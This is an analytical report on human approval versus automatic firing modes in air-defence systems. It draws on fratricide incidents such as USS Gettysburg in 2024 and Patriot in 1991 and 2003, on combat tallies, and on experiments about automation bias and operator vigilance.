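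In the early hours of 22 December local time (between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time), Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at two F/A-18s that were approaching the carrier. The crew of the first jet watched a missile climb and assumed its target was a drone. They ejected when it turned towards them, and it destroyed their jet. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and then another launch. Their pilot lit the afterburners, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire.

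At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had called an anti-ship missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was overseeing the fight for the admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ adds that people called for a ceasefire but others ignored or did not hear them.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators held Hodges responsible for the decision to shoot, which they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". Public accounts do not name the Aegis firing mode, but it was most likely semi-automatic. If the cruiser had been in Auto-Special, the investigators would have had to explain why nobody stopped the computer. The published findings instead concern the captain's decision to engage. Someone also targeted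 the third jet but did not take the last step, which is consistent with semi-automatic fire. The settings remain uncertain because the Navy blacked out so much of the document.

#### Why the jets looked like missiles

That night the crew lost several ways of recognising a friendly aircraft. Link 16, the data network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had worked badly for weeks and was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The IFF equipment failed intermittently, and its display sometimes left out the encrypted replies that only friendly forces can send. Shortly before the shots, one of the cruiser's helicopters was landing, so the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage. The radar on the E-2D early-warning aircraft overhead was also faulty. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that a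 new watch was taking over in the combat information centre at about that time.

The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was broken, so they could not judge how much a missing reply meant. To use invented figures, if working equipment gets a reply from 99 in 100 friendly aircraft, silence cuts the odds that an aircraft is friendly by a factor of 100. If faulty equipment gets a reply from only one in ten, silence cuts those odds by just a tenth. The screen looks the same in both cases, so a sailor who does not know about the fault will treat silence as near proof that the aircraft is not friendly, even though it is almost worthless as evidence.

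The investigators attributed the error partly to an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, and they faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The crew showed automation bias even though its captain was making the decision to fire. Kahn and colleagues had presented the Navy as the service that relied more on human judgement, but they had also warned that mishaps remain possible under stress even where an organisation works to reduce the bias.

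The crew also knew too little about the plan. Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strikes, and the watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would come back. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise for the whole group to two days. An officer in the group told investigators that the group never got to find out what did not work and try something else.

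More training together would have helped in a way that better displays could not, because knowledge of the jets' return plan does not depend on radar or IFF. A sailor who knew that two jets were still due back could have doubted the missile label even if every screen was wrong.

#### People who could have stopped it

Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that sailors across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shootdown. The investigators also concluded that the group's commanding admiral should have stopped the second shot. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of "forceful backup" among the causes. The Navy uses this term for speaking up, and persisting, when a superior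 seems to be making a mistake.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, had described such lapses months earlier in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, citing unnamed sources. In his account, one operator on Gettysburg received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landed. When the radar picked up the jet again, an operator labelled it an incoming missile. Another sailor recognised the jet from its radar signal but reported it by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act.

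These details are uncertain because Eyer wrote before the investigation was public, and the published findings do not confirm all of them. The findings do confirm the general pattern of faulty IFF, missing position reports and sailors who did not speak up forcefully enough about what they knew. Eyer goes too far in calling the engagement "inevitable", since his own account includes several people who could have prevented it by being more forceful.

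He also explains that an American strike group works by "command by negation". The captain in charge of air defence acts without asking permission, and the admiral or his battle watch captain can overrule him. An automatic mode works the same way, with a computer in place of the air defence captain. The supervisors on the carrier had a veto and a warning from the aircrew, yet they gave no order for almost five minutes. Their failure suggests that supervising an automatic weapon is hard partly because supervision itself is hard. A person who can only object has to notice the problem, be sure of it and then interrupt someone who is already acting.

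Eyer expected the Navy to blame the captain and ignore the wider problems. The investigators did blame Hodges most, but Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he too had failed to assess the risk that had built up in the group. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships as well. The Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and began 15 training initiatives. The Aviationist's report that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown is hard to reconcile with the faults described in the same article, though it may be true in the narrow sense that nothing on the launcher broke.

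### A German frigate asks its allies first

On 27 February 2024, the German frigate Hessen fired two SM-2 missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large remotely piloted drone, and both missed. The ship had just arrived in the Red Sea to join a European Union mission that protected merchant ships from Houthi attacks. *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024) reports that the drone was flying with its transponder off and that the Germans had asked nearby allies about it before firing.

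Given the enquiry, a person probably decided to shoot, although the German military declined to comment and the firing mode is not public. The enquiry also suggests that a lack of time was not the main problem. A Reaper cruises at roughly 100 metres per second, so it needs more than four minutes to cover 25 kilometres, the distance at which a ship might first detect a missile skimming the sea. Reapers also usually fly high enough for radar to detect them from much farther away.

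Asking the allies was sensible, but the value of their answer depended on how much they knew. Suppose the drone was equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and the allies knew about only half the friendly drones in the area. If they said it was not theirs, there would still be a one-in-three chance that it was friendly. Sprenger does not report their answer. The United States was running its own operations in the region alongside two separate naval missions, so a crew could easily have asked the wrong people.

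Business Insider attributes the misses to a technical malfunction in the frigate's radar system but gives no details. If that is right, the drone survived because the radar malfunctioned. No check caught the crew's mistake before they fired.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US Air Force F-15Es. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the official statement from the American headquarters for the region, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and announced an investigation.

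Many people took this to mean a missile battery on the ground. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) still called a Kuwaiti Patriot the consensus explanation and used the case to warn about automated weapons. But The Wall Street Journal had already reported, citing people familiar with the first accounts, that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles. People who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine for *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter.

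The fighter account is better supported. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* could not independently confirm it but thought the damage to one of the jets fitted a missile from another aircraft. Later video, discussed in TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, suggests the engagement was close enough that a pilot could have seen the target. The official phrase does not rule out a fighter, because a country's air defences can include fighters.

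The investigation's result does not appear to be public. In late September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that figures from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, list all three jets as lost to friendly fire. The figures do not show who fired or why, and until an inquiry establishes that, the case is not evidence for or against Patriot's automatic mode.

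If the fighter account is right, a pilot shot down three friendly aircraft in a single encounter. Tension among Kuwaiti forces may have contributed. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), citing the Journal, reports that an Iranian drone had recently killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port, and that Kuwaiti forces were on edge when their radar showed jets approaching.

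If the pilot had already decided that the formation was hostile, three separate decisions to fire would have offered little protection, because their errors would not have been independent. The matching reports from the Patriot batteries near Karbala had the same problem. Something similar may have happened on Gettysburg, where the second shot followed the first within about a minute.

### What approval adds, and where the record runs out

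| | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 | Hessen, 2024 | Kuwait, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The captain | The captain | Probably the crew, after asking allies | Probably a fighter pilot; no inquiry result |
| What the machine reported | A climbing aircraft with a civil IFF reply | "Unknown" tracks, with IFF replies missing | A drone with no transponder reply | Jets approaching, according to press accounts |
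| What information was missing | A clear display of altitude trend; the flight's identity | Working IFF and data link; the return plan | Reliable knowledge of allied drones | Not public |
| How long they had | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Not public for the first shot; about a minute between shots | Long enough to consult allies | Not public |

A little algebra separates the two ways in which these decisions went wrong. Let m be the chance that the machine mistakes a friendly or civilian aircraft for a target, and a the chance that a person then approves the shot. Let h be the chance that people fire at an aircraft the machine has tracked correctly. The risk to each aircraft under per-shot approval is then:

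risk = m × a + (1 − m) × h

If the crew left all firing to the machine, the risk would be m. Because m is small, approval makes the aircraft safer only if h is less than roughly m × (1 − a).

Suppose the machine makes this mistake with one aircraft in 10,000, and people catch nine in ten of its errors. Human approval then helps as long as people wrongly fire at fewer than nine in 100,000 of the aircraft that the machine has tracked correctly. Vincennes is the kind of error that h measures. Gettysburg belongs mostly under a, because the captain acted on tracks that the ship's equipment had failed to identify. If an operator applied the missile label, as Eyer's account says, Gettysburg belongs partly under each.

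In this formula, a is close to one when the only evidence is the display that shows the false label. Carlson on USS Sides, and some of the Patriot crews who held fire in 2003, did better because they checked whether the aircraft's behaviour fitted the label. Knowing the carrier's return plan would have let Hodges make a similar check.

Even when a launch requires a human action, it can happen without anyone having decided to attack. In October 1992, during an exercise, the American carrier USS Saratoga launched two Sea Sparrow missiles at the Turkish ship Muavenet. They hit 17 seconds later, killing five people including the captain, according to Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap*. The sailors at the missile consoles did not realize this was a drill, and they took the steps that led to the launch although those directing them did not intend to fire. The same thing happened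 in 2003, when the order to ready the Patriot launchers led to a launch.

These cases show that a human decision does not reliably prevent fratricide or the killing of civilians. They cannot show how often it does, because inquiries leave out the times when a sailor checked again and held fire. Suppose approval has failed four times. The public record would be the same whether approval had also stopped four mistaken shots, a success rate of 50%, or 396, a success rate of 99%.

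These accidents are also hard to compare with those in automatic mode. Commanders tend to choose automatic fire when missiles are coming in and human control when there are aircraft to sort out, so the shots that people approve include more of the difficult identifications. As with Phalanx, a count of accidents also means little without a measure of exposure, here the number of friendly and civilian aircraft that came within range.

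## What combat records show about use and error rates

Combat records seldom list a weapon's firing mode alongside the result of the shot, so nobody outside the armed forces can calculate an error rate for automatic fire. Outsiders can still ask how often crews enabled automatic firing in each campaign and what happened when they did. The clearest official answer covers the first days of the 1991 Gulf War.

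### Patriot's first week in combat

According to *False Alarms and False Targets*, a later Department of Defense account, computers alone made the firing decisions in Patriot batteries when the air war against Iraq began on 17 January 1991. Units afterwards switched to a manual mode in which operators decided when to fire, but the account does not date the change.

Between 18 and 23 January, the batteries falsely detected 20 missiles and launched 22 interceptors at them, or 24 by another official count. The radars were picking up stray signals from American equipment, including early-warning aircraft, airport radars and jamming pods on fighters. Faulty software misidentified these signals as targets. The Army corrected the software and put makeshift shrouds over the open backs of the radars. The Department of Defense found no false engagements after 23 January. If crews had also switched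 to manual mode by then, that may partly explain the improvement.

In one famous case, the Army credited a battery guarding the airfield at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, with the first combat intercept of a ballistic missile. Iraq did not fire at Dhahran until later, on 20 January, so the target was a phantom. Arms Control Wonk's *Missile Defender Day* points out that an advocacy group was still celebrating the anniversary after twenty years. Missile-warning satellites had given no alert, so a rule requiring a satellite alert before firing would have prevented the launch. But misread satellite data caused most of at least 60 other false alarms during the war. The satellites were therefore a useful check on the radar only because the two tended to go wrong for different reasons.

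Hawley traces the Army's later trust in automatic mode to its apparent success against Scuds in this war. If operators approved the shots for much of the war, some of that success came in manual mode.

### How many Scuds Patriot destroyed

Patriot's success against Scuds in the Gulf War is in serious doubt. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, claimed success against 33 of 33 Scuds, and President Bush claimed 41 of 42, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold*. The Army then lowered its estimate several times. By 1992 it believed that Patriot had destroyed as many as 52% of the Scuds, but it had high confidence in only 25%, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992).

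*Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found strong evidence of a kill, such as Patriot fragments in a recovered Scud, in about 9% of engagements. It found weaker evidence in another 16%. *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, in The Christian Science Monitor, gives a total of 47 engagements, so 9% is about four Scuds and 52% is about 24.

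The estimates differ so much partly because the battery's own computer recorded kills unreliably. Patriot missiles of that period exploded near the target to hit it with fragments. The computer recorded a "probable kill" if the missile exploded close to the target's calculated position, but the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance needed to destroy a warhead. Because the fragments spread out in two dimensions, a target six times as far away is hit by about one thirty-sixth as many. In the first attack on Riyadh, batteries fired 26 missiles at four Scuds and recorded kills against all four, according to the Department of Defense's *Scud Incidents in the Riyadh Area*.

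The Scuds also broke up as they fell, and Patriot could not reliably tell a warhead from a piece of fuel tank. The House committee found that at least 45% of the 158 Patriots launched in the war, or at least 71 missiles, were fired at debris or false targets. Only about a third of these were fired at the phantom targets of the first week.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, and a colleague studied television footage of about half the engagements and found no convincing evidence that Patriot had destroyed any warheads. Postol told the committee that nearly all the visible misses were by hundreds of metres. Patriot's defenders answered that a Scud travels 35 metres between video frames, so a successful intercept can look like a late explosion. That could explain apparent misses of a few tens of metres, but hardly misses of several hundred.

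Patriot's defenders had a better argument about damage on the ground. A Scud carried 500 to 600 pounds of explosive, enough to demolish most houses, and dozens of missiles did much less damage to the cities than the defenders expected. But the Army's main damage survey relied on one engineer who worked in Saudi Arabia for 24 days. It covered only about a third of the Saudi engagements and counted a warhead as destroyed whenever nobody had found damage. Many Scuds came down in the desert or the sea, and some that no Patriot had engaged were duds.

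Recordings from the batteries would have narrowed the dispute, but Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders refused to attach portable ones for fear that they might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did attach them, and on 11 February the recorded data revealed the timing error that let a Scud through at Dhahran two weeks later.

### The clock error at Dhahran

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains the fault. When the radar detected something that moved like a Scud, the computer predicted where it would appear next and processed only that area of the sky, called the range gate. The computer confirmed an object as a Scud if it appeared inside the gate and filtered out anything outside.

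The prediction depended on the system's clock, which counted tenths of a second from the moment the computer started. To convert this count into seconds, the computer had to multiply it by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. The loss was about a ten-millionth of a second per tick. A hundred hours contain 3.6 million ticks, so by then the clock was wrong by about a third of a second:

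| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances correspond to a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second. GAO gives a Scud's speed elsewhere as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the last distance about 575 metres.

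The Israeli data showed that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, which would take 20 hours at that rate. On 25 February, the battery protecting Dhahran's air base had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted by about five times the amount that made tracking impossible. No Patriot fired at the Scud that struck an American barracks that day, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

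Restarting the computer would have reset the error to zero and took no more than 90 seconds. But the designers had meant Patriot to move every few hours, and Army officials never used the Israeli data to work out the 20-hour limit. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

Neither firing mode could have saved the barracks, because the battery had no valid track to fire at. The attack also does not lower success rates that count only engagements, because the battery did not engage.

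### Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements

The count for the 2003 invasion of Iraq is much clearer. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley lists 11 engagements by American Patriot units. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), a summary of a *60 Minutes* broadcast, gives three friendly targets in 12 uses. The third is probably the F-16 whose pilot attacked a battery after its radar locked on to him. That battery did not fire, so Hawley's count is better.

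A figure of 18% suggests a very unreliable weapon, but a low error rate is enough to produce it when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties (flights by single aircraft) and nine missile attacks. Suppose that one sortie in 20,000 leads to a false missile classification that ends in a shot:

false targets = 41,000 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 2

share of engagements = 2 ÷ (2 + 9) ≈ 18%

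Friendly aircraft made up 18% of Patriot's engagements, but that share depends as much on how few missiles Iraq fired as on how Patriot performed. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same error rate would have produced a share of about 2%. If Iraq had fired none, the share would have been 100%.

The calculation is rough because some sorties never crossed an area that Patriot covered and others passed several batteries. If only a quarter crossed a covered area, the implied rate is one in 5,000. Two events are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so any rate from one in 170,000 sorties to one in 5,700 would be consistent with that count.

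The rate of false classifications was certainly higher than the rate of false shots. Riggs had reported hundreds of false missile tracks, and in the *60 Minutes* summary he adds that some were friendly aircraft. If there were 200 such tracks and two led to a shot, something prevented a shot in the other 99%, possibly the crews, the rules or the launchers' standby status. Outsiders know about these near misses largely because a reporter saw the screens.

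The nine successes are better supported by evidence than those of 1991. The U.S. Army claimed that Patriot had destroyed all nine missiles, and the Defense Science Board, using data from other sensors, confirmed eight and thought the ninth probable. But these missiles were easier targets. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) reports an analysis by Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, who noted that Iraq fired missiles slower than the Scud and that Patriot could not handle Iraqi cruise missiles flying close to the ground.

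Public accounts do not give the firing mode for each of the 11 engagements, and another source also contradicts Hawley's account of an automatic launch at the F/A-18. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses study that describes an operator who approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny". The 18% therefore measures Patriot and its crews together and cannot be attributed to automatic mode.

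The Army has since narrowed the mode's use. According to Brookings, the Army's manual allows crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but they typically use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. This rule alone would not have protected either aircraft in 2003, because in both cases the computer had reported a ballistic or anti-radiation missile. Hawley describes a stricter new setting, Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. It gives commanders the second look they had tried to get by putting launchers on standby.

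### Counting shots in the Red Sea

From late 2023, American warships in the Red Sea defended themselves and merchant ships against Houthi missiles and drones. In January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, the head of the Navy's surface forces, gave a tally of the first 15 months. *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) reports it as 220 missiles and 160 five-inch shells over 380 separate engagements. The 380 is probably the number of shots, because it is exactly the sum of 220 and 160, and TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* describes nearly 400 individual munitions. Ships often fire more than once at a target, so the number of engagements was presumably lower.

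Other totals do not match either. Ziezulewicz, in *What Red Sea Battles with the Houthis Have Taught the U.S. Navy*, reports more than 400 missiles and drones downed, which is more than the number of munitions in McLane's tally. Janes gives 770 "total engagements" for a single carrier group, including "non-kinetic" ones, which usually involve methods such as jamming. The destroyer USS Carney alone had 51, according to USNI News' *Destroyer USS Carney Returns Home After Seven Month Deployment, 51 Houthi Engagements*. These totals count different things, so combining them cannot produce an intercept rate. The best evidence of success is that the Houthis did not hit an American warship in those 15 months.

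Carney's watch team had less than a minute to spot and identify a threat and decide what to do during ballistic missile volleys, according to a sponsored article in Breaking Defense illustrated by Lockheed Martin. Lockheed makes Aegis and has an interest in selling faster systems, but the figure is plausible. It doesn't show that Carney needed automatic fire, because Prengaman and colleagues allowed only 15 seconds for a human decision.

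None of these tallies shows how often ships used Auto-Special. A naval analyst interviewed for Military Times' *What the Navy is learning from its fight in the Red Sea* (2024) did not know which doctrine the ships were using. The best-documented error of the campaign, USS Gettysburg's shots at two American fighters, most likely happened in a semi-automatic mode. If McLane's tally includes those two missiles, they make up about 1% of the 220. This figure is hard to compare with Patriot's 18% because it counts missiles instead of engagements, and because the Houthis gave the Navy many more real targets than Iraq gave Patriot in 2003.

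### An undetected drone and a stray interceptor

In the war with Iran in 2026, American and allied forces faced attacks on a much larger scale. A redacted Army inquiry, reviewed by ABC News, describes hundreds of ballistic missiles and thousands of attack drones. It finds that combined forces intercepted "most" Iranian strikes, which could mean anything from just over half to nearly all of them.

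The inquiry concerned the deadliest attack on American troops in that war. On 1 March, an Iranian drone hit a command centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, killing six soldiers and wounding dozens. Troops had gone in and out of bunkers for much of the night as alarms sounded, and had returned to work after an all-clear that morning. No radar or other sensor detected the drone, and no alarm sounded. Survivors remembered hearing a strange noise for about ten seconds before the explosion. One soldier told investigators that the regional command had said access to counter-drone equipment at the port "was not a priority".

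Automatic authority to fire cannot help against a target that the system never detects. The chance of stopping an attack is roughly a product of three others:

chance of stopping it = chance of detecting it × chance of firing in time × chance of hitting

Suppose a defence detects 60% of low-flying drones, fires in time at 80% of those, and hits 90% of the ones it fires at. It stops 43% of the drones. If automatic mode let it fire in time at every drone it detected, it would stop 54%. If better sensors instead raised detection to 90%, it would stop 65%, even with the slower crew. At Port Shuaiba the chance of detection turned out to be zero, as it had effectively been at Dhahran.

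Eight days later, an explosion over the Mahazza neighbourhood in Bahrain injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair conclude with moderate-to-high confidence that an American-operated Patriot interceptor passed over the neighbourhood, and believe that its explosion at low altitude caused most of the damage. They worked from a video in which one interceptor's smoke trail climbs steeply while a second interceptor flies low towards the horizon. The second disappears behind a building, and a flash follows 1.3 seconds later.

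The building's roof was two degrees above the camera's horizontal. At a distance of 5.4 to 6.1 kilometres, the interceptor was therefore only about 240 metres above sea level when it disappeared, 1,000 to 1,700 metres short of the damaged area. To cover that gap in 1.3 seconds, it had to travel at roughly 770 to 1,300 metres per second, which is plausible for a Patriot that has not yet reached its top speed of about 1,500. Lewis and colleagues consider an Iranian drone less likely, partly because no drone debris was found. They attribute the battery to the United States because it had been at the site since at least 2009 and Bahrain had no Patriots of its own before 2024.

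A flight path cannot establish which firing mode the battery was in. A low shot would suit a drone or cruise missile, and the manual Brookings describes would require an operator to approve firing at either, but a malfunctioning interceptor can also fly low. Either way, a count of misidentified aircraft leaves out the danger to people under the interceptor's path. They can be injured even when the target is correctly identified, and an operator who approves the shot may be unable to prevent that if the missile then fails.

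### How the counts can mislead

The habit of saving automatic mode for heavy attacks would distort any comparison with shots that people approved, even if the armed forces published both counts. Suppose the error rate is one false shot per 20,000 friendly flights in both modes:

| | Automatic, during heavy attacks | Human approval, on quieter days |
|---|---|---|
| Real missiles engaged | 90 | 1 |
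| Friendly flights | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Expected false shots | 0.1 | 2 |
| False share of all engagements | 0.1% | 67% |

These invented figures make automatic mode look hundreds of times safer, although the two modes are equally accurate. The bias could also work against automatic mode, since a heavy attack brings jamming, debris and stray signals that create false tracks.

A fair comparison would also need counts of near misses and of friendly aircraft correctly left alone. The 41,000 sorties of 2003 roughly approximate the second count, but the Red Sea tallies include neither count.

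The Navy is now much better able to collect such data than the Army was in 1991. According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, McLane said that retrieving and analysing a ship's data took about 40 days after the first Red Sea engagement, but about 48 hours by January 2025. If the data include the crew's settings, Navy analysts could check, for every track that met a doctrine statement's conditions, whether the ship fired and who or what decided.

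## What experiments show about people supervising automatic weapons

Combat records make it hard to separate the effects of a firing mode from the conditions in which crews chose it. In a laboratory, researchers can keep the attack the same and change only the display, the machine's advice or the operator's task. But few published experiments have used air defence crews, and none seems to have compared the firing modes of Patriot or Aegis directly. The best evidence comes from simulated ship defence, aircraft recognition tests and experiments on other automated systems, including cars.

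### When the operator does nothing

Researchers who study how people supervise machines call per-shot approval "management by consent" and automatic mode with a human veto "management by exception". Bertuccelli applies these terms to Patriot's two modes and notes that consent is slower but involves more human thought.

If operators always decided in time, the two arrangements would give the same result. They differ when the operator is distracted, confused or too slow. Suppose an operator decides in time on 70% of tracks and gets 90% of those right:

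| | Consent | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Real missiles engaged | 63% | 93% |
| Friendly aircraft fired at, if the machine has mislabelled them | 7% | 37% |

The whole difference comes from the 30% of tracks on which the operator does nothing. The calculation assumes that people judge equally well in both modes, which an experiment would have to test. Someone who must press a button may examine each track more carefully, or may start pressing it out of habit.

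In their study of Aegis and Patriot, Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong direction from the machine, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. If the weapon needs the crew's consent to fire, the crew can shoot down a friendly aircraft only by wrongly approving the shot, but if the weapon fires unless the crew stops it, the crew can do so simply by failing to act.

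Automation also affects who gets the blame. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that decision support systems are particularly vulnerable to ethical problems of automation and accountability, which designers do not always recognise. For example, after a Patriot system shot down an F/A-18, the Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for not using his veto.

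Bertuccelli was puzzled that crews kept using automatic mode even though they knew the radar produced false targets. He tried to explain this with signal detection theory, in which a crew fires when the evidence passes a threshold. That threshold depends on how common real missiles are and how serious each kind of mistake would be. False targets should make a crew more cautious, but Patriot crews did not seem to change their threshold or lose trust in the system.

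His own estimates of the deaths from each kind of error may explain much of this. He estimated that a missed missile could kill up to thousands of people and that shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If a missed missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken shot would kill two, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance of a real missile is above 0.2% (2 ÷ 1,002). If the missile would kill 28 people, as the Scud at Dhahran did, the threshold rises to about 7%. A track with odds of 20 to 1 against being a real missile has a 4.8% chance of being one, so a crew that feared a chemical attack should fire at it, while a crew that expected an ordinary warhead should not. What commanders tell a crew about the enemy's warheads can therefore matter as much to the decision to fire as what they say about the radar.

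Crews also had little chance to learn a better threshold. According to Bertuccelli, their simulators did not train them for false targets.

### Why rare errors are the hardest to catch

People watching for rare events soon start to miss more of them. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

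An operator can also watch a screen attentively without understanding it. Situation awareness, in the definition Hawley uses, means noticing what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. The crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the track but misidentified it.

The Army Research Laboratory's Patriot Vigilance project, which Hawley led, took its name from Major General Vane's complaint about a "lack of vigilance". Its 2004 assessment was a case study, for which staff read inquiry documents, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train. Their account of how the Army came to trust the system too much is plausible. The project's name is slightly misleading, though, because they did not measure how often operators miss a false track or how quickly their attention fades. Vane had also complained of "absolute trust in automation", which is a different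 problem. Shorter watches might help bored operators notice tracks, but would do little to stop alert operators from believing a wrong label.

Cars provide more evidence of how supervision declines in practice. Kahn and colleagues cite studies in which drivers who trusted automated assistance took longer to react to emergencies or ignored warnings, and in which misuse began after only a few drives. In 2016 Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot and wrote that he had missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls, although he knew he was supposed to be watching.

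More reliable automation can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Part of this is a reasonable response to experience. An operator might notice 80% of a machine's errors but also wrongly doubt 2% of its correct recommendations. If the machine is wrong one time in ten, 82% of the operator's doubts are justified. If it is wrong one time in a thousand, only 4% are, even though the operator is equally skilled. After a few months of mostly false alarms, most people would stop raising doubts and so fail to catch a real error.

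### New displays for captains after Vincennes

After USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the US Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the programme's attempt to build better displays for a ship's captain and tactical action officer.

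Earlier analyses for the programme had found that these officers mostly work by recognition. Of the exchanges of information they used to assess a situation, 87% involved matching events to something they had seen before, and 12% involved building a story to explain what they saw. They chose nearly all their actions by recognising which tactic the rules of engagement called for. Recognition is fast, but an officer who expects an attack can easily mistake something else for one.

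In tests with the Navy's existing displays, experienced officers made mistakes much like those made on Vincennes. They confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and kept to their first assessment of a threat after new information arrived. The researchers attributed many of these errors to the limits of memory and attention, which suggests that the mistakes on Vincennes were not simply the result of a bad crew.

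The new displays left the decisions to the officers and mainly reorganised data that the ship already had. One plotted a track's height and distance over time, so officers did not have to remember earlier readings. Another listed the actions the ship's orders called for and when to take them. A third showed the evidence for and against the current assessment and the assumptions behind it. To treat an aircraft as a threat, for example, an officer might have to assume that it carried a weapon.

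Eight expert teams tested a prototype in a simulator. Each team ran four scenarios, two with the new displays and two without, and the researchers varied the order. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous tracks and little time.

| Measure | With the new displays |
|---|---|
| Critical tracks identified early and midway through | Significantly more |
| Critical tracks identified late | No difference |
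| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Warnings sent and radars aimed at tracks | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Significantly fewer |
| Share of talk about the critical tracks | No significant difference |

Morrison and colleagues report enough statistics to estimate the size of one effect, the drop in spoken sensor data (t(15) = 2.16). If the test compared 16 matched pairs of runs, the drop was about half a standard deviation (2.16 ÷ √16 = 0.54), a moderate effect. But there were only eight teams, so each would have contributed two pairs, which is weaker evidence than 16 independent pairs.

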